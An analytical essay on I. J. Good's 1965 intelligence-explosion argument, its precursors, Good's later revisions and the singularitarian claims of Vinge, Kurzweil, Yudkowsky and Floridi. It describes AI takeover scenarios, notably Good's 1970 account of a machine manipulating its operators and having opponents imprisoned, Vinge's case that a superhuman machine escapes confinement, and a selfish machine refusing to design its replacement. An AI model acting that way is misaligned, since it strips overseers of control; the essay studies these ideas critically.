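# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the core claims of the technological singularity

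## What I. J. Good claimed in 1965

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because capable machines design more capable ones. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every kind of thinking would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. Much of the later debate about a "technological singularity" starts from that argument.

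Good's 1965 paper used neither "recursive self-improvement" nor "technological singularity", two terms from the later debate. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system uses its gains in ability to produce further gains in itself or its successors. The technological singularity is a looser term for a point beyond which people can no longer foresee or steer technological change, usually because superhuman intelligence is driving it. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge traced the word back to a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He quoted Good as someone who had seen some of its implications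 in the 1960s.

Good (1916–2009) received his doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge in 1941 and went to work at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. According to his curriculum vitae (Good, 2004), he was the main statistician there under Alan Turing, then the chess champion Hugh Alexander, and then the mathematician Max Newman. He later lectured at Manchester, where he also worked on early computers, and spent eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters, Britain's signals intelligence agency. During a few weeks as a consultant to IBM in 1958/59, he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists him as a major contributor to Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. He applies this way of thinking in the 1965 paper, attaching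 a rough probability to most of his claims, so the few unhedged ones stand out.

The title page lists Good's addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton, but he wrote the text before those appointments. He based it on talks he gave in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, and in January 1963, at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. For most of that time he was in the United States at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where he worked from 1962 to 1964, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, pages 31 to 88, with a 1965 copyright date, though some catalogues list it under 1966.

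### The passage, sentence by sentence

The argument takes up one paragraph of five sentences, near the start of the second section. The first sentence defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every mathematician and engineer but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not qualify, and neither would one that only matched the best human in each field. The definition covers only performance and leaves open what the machine is made of and whether it is conscious.

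In the second sentence, Good argues that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine is far better at it than any person and "could design even better machines". He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Good moves here from what such a machine could do to what he is certain would happen. He doesn't define "intelligence explosion" or give its rate, the number of machine generations or an upper limit, but he refers the reader to three of his own earlier pieces. In a note to one of them, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he explained "explosive" development as progress far faster than any science had yet seen.

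In the third sentence, Good draws the conclusion that people quote most, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". People could still invent things, but they would no longer have to, because machines would do it better. Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". One online collection of his quotations ends the sentence before this condition, which makes his claim look unconditional.

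Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He does not require people to work out a method before they switch it on, but the machine must already be cooperative when they ask for one. He does not say how likely that is or how a designer might bring it about. The condition also applies only to the "last invention" clause. Good attaches no condition to the intelligence explosion in the sentence before, so on his account a machine that was not docile would set it off just as well.

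In the last two sentences Good calls it "curious" that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction, and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He then discusses a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The paper therefore describes both a machine that designs its successor and a machine that expands itself, which the modern term "recursive self-improvement" covers, although Good gives the second only one sentence, in reply to an objection.

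### Value, survival and cost

Good described the intelligence explosion as part of a case for spending money on an ultraintelligent machine. He explains in his introduction that the machine will be very expensive, so he has to say briefly what it would be worth.

That case begins with the paper's first line, which people who quote the famous paragraph tend to omit: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never really argues for this startling claim. The closest he comes is to say in the second section that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and to suggest that such machines might solve the social problems they create as well as those due to "microbes and men". He names no particular danger that would destroy humanity without the machine, and he does not explain why it must be built early.

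Good is also less sure that the machine would be a blessing than his opening line implies. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million. Good reasons that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more than one Keynes, and he suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or about $10^{17}$ pounds. But he adds that "the sign is uncertain". The value might be hugely negative, and he mentions the possibility that the human race "will become redundant". He also asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether its owners ought to dismantle it once it is obsolete. The enthusiasm of the opening line and the worry behind the control proviso appear within a few pages of each other, and Good does not try to reconcile them.

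Good's cost estimates were much smaller. He thought that simulating a whole brain and its body might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, and joked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

Good also used economics to answer the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He defined ultraintelligence as far above human level, and this estimate was his reason for thinking that engineers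 who reached human level would not be stuck there for long. He offered no calculation to support the estimate.

### What fills most of the paper

The phrase "intelligence explosion" occurs three times in the 58 pages of Good's paper, in the famous paragraph, the reply to Bowden and the conclusions. Nearly everything else is about how a brain stores and recalls meanings, and how a machine might do the same. The longest section, on "cell assemblies and subassemblies", is twenty pages long.

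Good starts from a theory that the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large set of neurons that stays active together for perhaps half a second. A familiar word, for instance, would have its own assembly. Learning consists of changes in the strength of the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Hebb did not at first assume that neurons also inhibit one another, but P. M. Milner pointed out that without inhibition an assembly would spread through the whole cortex. In the version Good adopts, an active assembly inhibits the rest of the cortex while it lasts.

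In his modification, Good supposed that when an assembly tires and breaks up, it leaves behind smaller, more densely connected groups of neurons, called subassemblies. These keep reverberating for between a second and several minutes, typically about ten seconds. Two thoughts are associated to the extent that their assemblies share subassemblies. The next thought then depends on current sensory input, the active assembly, and what remains of the last several assemblies.

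Good illustrates this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit alone cannot determine the next one, since each digit occurs many times and is followed by different digits. But if no run of six digits repeats within the first 500, the last six are always enough. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. Subassemblies that die away at different rates would keep the necessary record, because the ones still active would show which digits came recently and in what order.

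Good gave recall a mathematical form as well, which he took from document retrieval. Let $D$ be the memory a person wants and $W_1, \dots, W_m$ the clues. If the clues are statistically independent, both in general and given $D$, then

$$\log P(D \mid W_1, \dots, W_m) = \log P(D) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} I(D : W_i),$$

where $I(D : W_i)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which clue $W_i$ raises or lowers the probability of $D$. This is Bayes' theorem with logarithms taken. Two independent clues that each make a memory ten times likelier make it a hundred times likelier together. Real clues overlap, so the formula needs correction terms for pairs of clues, triples and so on, and their number quickly gets out of hand for an ordinary computer. Good guessed that the brain manages these interactions up to about the sixth or seventh order, by means of subassemblies that several assemblies share, and that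 this explains why human recall seems close to magic.

Good then turned to hardware. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a machine might have to consult the associations of 450 million pairs, and a computer that works through lists one after another would be slow. Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but the brain has billions of neurons working at once, so he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He pictured a vast artificial neural network whose units communicate with their neighbours through tiny short-range radio sets. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of a connection. The machine would also have a conventional computer and a large information store.

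Such a machine would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Good thought most of the difficulty would be in reaching the intelligence of an ape, because how a baby gets to know the world impressed him more than anything that comes later. He also thought spending more money could make up for a less clever design, so a well-designed machine with about a billion components might be taught to reach ultraintelligence, and so might a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

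The radio sets look dated now. The general picture, a very large parallel network that learns language through training rather than through explicit rules of meaning, has held up much better than the neurophysiology Good used to support it. None of this detail bears on the explosion, because the subassembly theory is only about the first ultraintelligent machine. Good writes in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

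### The forecast

Good returns to the explosion in his conclusions, which he introduces as "primarily the opinions of the writer". He judges it "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine, that it will be the last invention people need to make, and that it will "transform society in an unimaginable way". The last phrase is the closest the paper comes to the later idea of a singularity. Good omits the condition about docility here, beginning a habit that others continued.

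Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership. He thought that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would encourage large grants for the next stage. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing and perhaps his cost estimates. But the inference in his famous paragraph doesn't depend on a date, because it concerns what would follow once such a machine existed.

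## How Good arrived at the argument, and how he later revised it

Good described an intelligence explosion to an audience at IBM in December 1958, well before the 1965 paper, and he had been speculating in print about superhuman machines since 1951. Earlier writers had already made parts of the argument, predicting that machines would overtake humanity, that this might happen fast, and that a machine might build a better machine.

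### What the precursors had, and what they lacked

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, arranged these writers in a timeline that starts in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler. In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler treated machines as humanity's evolutionary successors and predicted that they would eventually "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He proposed destroying every machine immediately. But he expected the change to take ages, with people improving the machines a little every day, and he described nothing that would speed up progress once the machines became clever.

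Turing added a claim about speed in a 1951 talk. He thought it probable that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He had in mind computers that improve by learning, and did not suggest that one machine would design the next.

John von Neumann came closest. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he argued that an automaton above a certain "critical size" could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself", and that the process could become "explosive". Ordinary experience suggests that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, but he thought this was true only of fairly simple machines. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took up von Neumann's proposal in 1952. He imagined a machine that assembles a copy of itself from parts in its surroundings and puts a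 copy of its program into it. He added that since such a machine could learn, it could also make other machines better adapted to its environment.

Here machines do make better machines, and in von Neumann's version the process runs away. But von Neumann's automata improve because they are complex enough to build something more complex. Neither man argued that a cleverer machine would be a better engineer, or discussed what would happen to people. The word "singularity" appeared in print separately, in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published his recollection of a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology in general. Vinge later cited that conversation.

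### From a book review to the IBM lecture

In a note to his 1962 essay, Good refers readers who want more on "explosive" progress to a page he wrote for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951. The page is part of his review of Douglas Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). Most of the review covers matters such as whether computers should work in decimal or binary. Near the end, Good considers whether machines could ever "think for themselves", meaning that they would handle symbols in a useful way that nobody could predict. Hartree had kept an open mind on this. Good replies that if future machines could do it, machines from before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and some random numbers in memory. He writes that a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle", and that it would probably go from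 being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming.

A machine that programs itself has taken over part of its designers' job, which helps explain why Good later cited the review. But he doesn't say there that the machine would program itself better than people had, or that the improved machine would then improve itself again, so the review doesn't describe an intelligence explosion. It does link the idea to Turing, whom Good names as someone who had already studied the question. According to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men had talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players at Bletchley Park during the war.

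Good had the argument by 17 December 1958, when he lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM issued the text the following June as a research report, Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it is about the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons. In the simplest version, a mosaic of sensory points feeds through random connections into association units, which feed two response units. The experimenter tries to train the network to tell one kind of shape from another by choosing which response unit sends back reinforcement. Good thought this a reasonable line of research but had little to report in its favour. Rosenblatt had recently announced that his new theorems superseded his old ones and that the new ones were also incorrect. Good listed the choice of a good name, with the publicity and the $100,000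 grant that followed, first among Rosenblatt's contributions.

The lecture also gives a general account of learning that is closer to the modern idea of recursive self-improvement than anything in the famous 1965 paragraph. Good says that an organisation with a procedure for pursuing an aim learns if it modifies that procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, of "type II", which experience may also improve, and so on upwards. He also imagines an automaton that rewards itself whenever it finds a better way of classifying its experiences, so that it could sometimes improve without responding outwardly to a stimulus.

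Good then asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved. Statisticians could already measure how well a method separates data points into clusters, but Good had no such criterion for anything more general. He suggested that the machine should favour simple hypotheses and that, until somebody could measure simplicity properly, it would need an equivalent of the pleasure people take in a simple and cogent idea. A machine that designs its own successors would also have to tell which designs were better, but Good did not raise this problem in his argument for the explosion.

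That argument takes up one short paragraph at the end of Good's lecture. Once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can have it design an even better one. At this point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. People will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer have to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. The important thing, therefore, is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

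Good was less precise in 1958 than in 1965 about where the process starts. He did not say what would make a machine good enough, and a machine might be able to improve its own design once and then get stuck. In 1965 he set the starting point by defining an ultraintelligent machine. This makes it safer to infer that a better machine would follow, but it delays the explosion until a more capable machine exists. Good was more direct about control in the 1958 lecture, where he explicitly mentioned extermination and made people responsible for setting the machines' aims. His 1965 proviso was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it.

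Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near "the critical size", in which case there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Von Neumann also used the words "critical size" and "explosion". Good's references include one paper by von Neumann and three items by McCulloch, but not von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949. The shared vocabulary does not settle whether Good knew the lectures, because anybody describing a runaway process after Hiroshima might have borrowed the language of the atomic bomb.

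The premise about critical size has not held up, because useful machines came well before very good ones. Barrat lists speech and handwriting recognition, credit approval and robot control among the uses people had found for artificial neural networks decades after the lecture, long before anyone had a machine of the kind Good meant. This removes Good's own reason for expecting a short transition, though someone might still expect one because machines had begun to design machines.

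Good's December 1958 lecture also corrects a common story about his motives. In Barrat's account, IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960, and the intelligence explosion followed in the talks of 1962. Barrat suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and President Kennedy's assassination, among other things, may have set Good thinking about what such a machine could do for humanity. But Good gave the lecture years before either event, and he finished the first draft of the 1965 paper seven months before Kennedy's death. Good's own explanation is a better guide. Barrat also reports that Good told the statistician David Banks in 1996 that he came to write the paper after delving into artificial neural networks. The Cold War may well account for the paper's opening line about the survival of man, but nothing like that line appears in the lecture, which describes the machine as something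 people may or may not survive.

### The 1962 essay

In his 1962 essay, part of an anthology he edited, Good tried to show how engineers might build a machine capable of designing a better one. He observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would bring it to the level of the baby Newton and beyond. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

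The weak point here is that the argument uses evolutionary time to measure engineering difficulty. Evolution may have spent a long time on lizards for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to build, and the last million years may contain a step that was quick but is hard to copy. Good considered one reason why intelligence might stop rising near the human level. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why genius is close to madness, and why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations. Adults often maltreat both geniuses and madmen in their youth, and the human head may already be as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, a limit that need not apply to a machine.

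Good expected medicine and information retrieval to make "giant strides every month" after the new machines arrived, and thought human scientists might have to accept a lesser role. He thought the machines would also have to give political and economic advice, at least to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused. They would communicate so efficiently that it might be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

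A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. The essay already contains the reply that Good repeated in 1965, that such a machine could be allowed to improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This answers the objection that the explosion might never start, but it does not make a selfish machine safe. In effect, Good recommends giving the machine more capacity because it is looking after its own interests.

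Good hoped that there would eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He was not very worried about rivalry between the superpowers. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he thought, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. The tone is playful ("Oracles of the world unite!"), and it is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He gave no reason why two machines with different owners should want to merge, or why the merged machine should take orders from the United Nations.

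In the essay, Good is more careful about whether any of this will happen. He writes that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely "fantastically useful" for jobs that need a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. The main hope for an explosive development would then lie in specially bred men and women, who might in turn remove the ceiling. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. A bracketed note after his text, signed "A. Ed.", makes a separate objection that some scientific problems might hold up even an excellent machine for a very long time. The note's example, psychical research, has aged badly, but the objection that a very intelligent machine need not produce fast results has held up.

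### Four forecasts

| Written | What Good expected | When | How he put his confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1972 to 1988 | Odds on that it comes within 100 years; the dates apply only if it does |
| 1962 | The oracle and the explosive development of science | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century | More probable than not |
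| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within a few decades | Worth preparing for even if the chance of an early arrival is small |

The range in the first row comes from Good's guess of 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives $20/1.5 \approx 13$ years at the lower end and $20 \times 1.5 = 30$ years at the upper end. A statistician would write an error this way if he thought he might be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years. Good did not say how likely the true figure was to fall within the range. Given his view about critical size, he expected an ultraintelligent machine to follow soon after a "really useful" artificial brain, even though the latter sounds much more modest.

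Good's reasons for optimism in 1958 were mostly about hardware. The cortex has an enormous number of neurons, but he expected electronic units to be more reliable than neurons and, within ten years, perhaps a million times as fast. He also thought engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly and wastefully, though he granted that evolution had had a very long time and a wide area to work in. In another speculation of 1962, quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, he imagined components that would pulse $10^{10}$ times a second by 1978, and thought a million of them might well be enough to model the cortex.

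The guess of 1978 is 1958 plus 20, so Good had not changed his mind in the intervening four years. The 1965 forecast is harder to compare because it gives only a date by which the machine would more likely than not have been built, and Good could have said the same while still expecting it in 1978. But in that paper he did not expect the large grants for the next stage until about 1980, so he had moved the machine itself to some time after that. By 1970 he was again giving his estimate in decades from the present.

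His cost estimates did not converge either. In 1958 he put the price of one machine good enough to design a better one at $100 million. In 1965 he estimated that a full simulation of the brain and body would cost a thousand times as much, though he hoped a cheaper design would do. He had no working machine to extrapolate from in either year. He counted neurons and guessed a price for each, or guessed what a government might pay. The figures are useful as a record of what he believed, but his predicted dates were wrong, which is evidence against his method of estimating.

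### Second thoughts, 1970 to 1998

Good returned to the ultraintelligent machine many times. Its entry in Good (2003), *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography*, cites more than a dozen of his publications, and one of its sub-headings is "important problem and therefore ignored". In Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he made his most practical proposal, that people concerned about the machine's dangers should start an association to deal with them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. He thought it worth starting early even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, because the repercussions would be enormous, whether good or bad.

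The 1970 paper also contains his fullest account of how control could fail. Some people had proposed having someone ready to switch off the power. Good replied that the machine could first recommend who should operate it, choosing well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned or executed. In this story the machine doesn't need to break out of anything, because people follow its advice until they can no longer refuse. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

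This is hard to reconcile with the 1965 proviso, which relied on the machine's advice to keep it under control, because in 1970 that advice is how the machine escapes control. A person advised by a machine far cleverer than himself may be unable to tell whether it is docile or scheming, and Good offered no test to distinguish the two.

He also asked whether human extinction at the hands of machines would be the worst outcome. If machines cannot be conscious, a society of them would carry on in a complex and interesting manner, but nobody would be there to experience it, so this "zombie world" would have zero value. Good thought many human societies had been worse than that, because most of their people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. His reasoning is consistently utilitarian, and it shows that he could contemplate the end of humanity calmly while he was still hopeful about the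 machine.

By 1982 Good was writing about ethical machines. He noted that after 2,500 years philosophers were still far from solving their problems, and asked whether somebody had to solve them before anyone could design an adequate ethical machine. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the solutions. This applies his 1965 proviso to ethics, and it raises the 1970 difficulty again, since people would need some reason to trust the machine's moral conclusions before they had a settled account of what makes such a conclusion good.

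The last document is a biography Good wrote of himself in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. According to Barrat, the society asked for the biography, and Good wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for some thirty years. In it Good quotes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, about the survival of man, as his words "during the Cold War", and says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

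Barrat calls this a U-turn, and Pendleton remembered it as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion, but the text shows only that Good had changed his estimate of which outcome was likelier. He does not withdraw the argument that capable machines would design more capable ones, and a takeover by machines would make little sense without it. He had already recognized the danger, since extermination was one of his two outcomes in 1958, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He expressed the new estimate only as a suspicion, in a light-hearted note about his own life, and Barrat is the only source for the wording.

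Good's reason in 1998 was that rivalry between countries stops anyone from holding back. This reversed his view in 1962, when he imagined American and Russian machines settling their countries' rivalry by joining together. Others had made the later argument decades before. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who reasoned in 1966 that a nation led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the world, so some nation would build one sooner or later. Whether Good was right about the lemmings depends on whether governments and companies behave this way, and his change of mind is not evidence that they do.

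## The three claims of singularity belief and what each must establish

Good's paragraph describes what would follow if somebody built one kind of machine. Fifty years later, both critics and admirers read it as the founding text of a doctrine that such machines are coming, that they endanger humanity, and that people alive now must act. Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and a small movement of self-declared believers added most of that doctrine, little of which is in Good's paragraph.

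### How the argument became a doctrine

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge quotes Good's paragraph with the proviso about docility, followed by an ellipsis and Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. The two passages look like a single prediction when joined this way, but they are about 45 pages apart in Good's paper.

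Vinge thought Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The machine Good described, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also added unpredictability, which separates the singularity from Good's explosion. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not predict what minds greater than their own would do. Good had said only that the machine would transform society in an unimaginable way.

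Taken strictly, unpredictability undermines the rest of the doctrine, because nobody could then say that machines will dominate the world after the event or that a precaution taken today will improve it. Vinge took it less strictly and made predictions of his own. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would find a way out within a few years of his own time. He thought building rules into the machine would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the unrestricted ones. He thought competition would also defeat any ban, since a country that held back would only ensure that someone else got there first. He believed people could still influence the starting conditions, and that a small push could have large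 effects, but he admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one.

Vinge also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would then have very powerful computers that never "woke up".

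The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger readership, above all with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He described a period, beginning around 2045, in which technological change would be fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. Growth rates would remain finite, but the change would look like a rupture in history to people without technological enhancement. Kurzweil extrapolates long exponential trends in computing and other technologies, and expects them to produce superhuman machine intelligence, among other things. Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better machine. Either could be right without the other. Computers might keep improving for decades with people doing all the designing, or a machine might start an intelligence explosion after the historical trends had flattened.

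Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, turned it into a name for activists. In a message headed *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he announced a mailing list and said he would approve each subscription. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) required more than belief, defining a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. His *The Plan to Singularity*, from the same period, gave 2010 as the target date and explained why 2005 would be better.

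Kurzweil then broadened "singularitarian" again, to mean anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on its implications for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala (2013), notes that others have applied the word to anyone who predicts a singularity. A claim about what singularitarians believe may therefore be true of one group and false of another. The first activists wanted to hasten the singularity, which is nearly the opposite of the duty of caution that critics later ascribed to them. But caution was already emerging in 2001, when Yudkowsky revised his principles and accepted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms.

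### Floridi's three dogmas and the believers' own versions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, wrote the neatest summary of the doctrine, and he wrote it as an opponent. In the spring of 2015, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, he attributed "three dogmas" to singularitarians:

- The creation of some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to happen in the foreseeable future (the likelihood claim).
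- Humanity runs a major risk of domination by it (the domination claim).
- Preventing the singularity, or making sure that it is benign, is "a primary responsibility of the current generation" (the responsibility claim).

Floridi (2016) brought the summary to a wider public in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published in the magazine *Aeon* on 9 May 2016. The essay opens with Good's paragraph, quoted in full, including the docility proviso. Floridi reworked the summary again in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022).

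Floridi uses the words "dogma" and "Church of Singularitarians" because he regards the whole outlook as a faith. He is equally critical of the "AItheists", who hold that genuine machine intelligence is impossible. He thinks machines are getting better than people at more and more tasks but have no intelligence at all. This is a weaker objection to Good than it sounds, because Good's definition covers only performance, so a machine without any understanding would still be ultraintelligent if its work were good enough.

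In 2022 Floridi changed the first dogma to the claim that artificial ultraintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible", in a future that only some believers consider foreseeable. Hardly anyone denies that ultraintelligence is "not impossible", and that alone gives nobody a reason to act, whereas the claim that it is "likely" needs strong evidence. The new wording may be fair to believers who retreat to bare possibility when pressed, but it also makes it easy to refute the weakest version and assume that the others have been refuted too.

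The more careful proponents claim something in between. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, examined three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Floridi's first dogma combines the first two claims. Separating them lets a reader accept that machines will one day match people and still doubt that they will far surpass them. Good had argued from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones by guessing that an ultraintelligent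 machine would cost about twice as much as one of ordinary human ability.

The same year, John Danaher divided the subject differently in *The Singularity* (Danaher, 2012), on his philosophy blog. His three theses are that an intelligence explosion will happen, that any machine above human level is highly likely to be unfriendly, and that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly one. He places the explosion thesis at the top of a scale, one step above the view that machines will surpass people without setting off a runaway process. He points out that many of the dangers would exist even without a runaway process, though perhaps in a milder form. The domination claim could therefore be true even if Good's argument failed.

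David Wood, a futurist and self-described singularitarian, set out six views in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. He holds that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human common sense and general knowledge, is possible and could emerge within a few decades. He also holds that it would fundamentally change human existence, would be very hard to control, and could turn out very badly or very well. Wood's list includes no duty, and neither does Danaher's or Muehlhauser and Salamon's. Readers may well infer one, but they need further premises to do so.

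Good held the likelihood claim from 1958 onwards, with changing dates. He recognised the danger just as early, but he suspected that extinction was the more likely outcome only in the 1998 note that Barrat found. His sense of duty changed most. In 1965 he wanted people to build the machine early. In 1970 he proposed an association to deal with its dangers, though he never called this a primary duty. That was the closest he came to the responsibility claim, and so to holding all three claims together. By 1998 he thought nobody could prevent a takeover, and people can hardly have a duty to do the impossible.

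### The ten conditions

Each claim combines several assertions, any of which might be false while the others are true. The likelihood claim combines four if the machines arrive as Good described, designed by other machines.

1. Machines can surpass the best human designers of machines. This is less than Good's definition requires. Danaher, following the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that it does not even matter whether there is such a thing as general intelligence. It is enough if machines can have some ability that amplifies itself and improves other useful abilities along with it.
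2. Each generation's gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next. If every improvement is half the size of the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only twice the first. Someone also has to say what is growing. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper, assumes that any such hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts accelerating growth in it, and predicts that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Good never specified the quantity.
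3. Compute, experiments and energy do not throttle the process. Compute is the computing power that people or machines use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. A machine that thinks of a better chip in an afternoon must still wait for a factory to make it, and sometimes the only way to test an idea about training is to train another system.
4. It happens in the foreseeable future. Danaher thinks the date hardly affects whether the subject deserves thought, since even a thousand years is short in the scale of history. It does affect what anyone should do this decade. Floridi complains that believers prefer dates close enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetimes. Vinge's deadline of 2030 is not open to that complaint.

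The domination claim has three conditions. It speaks only of a major risk, so they need not be certain, or even likely.

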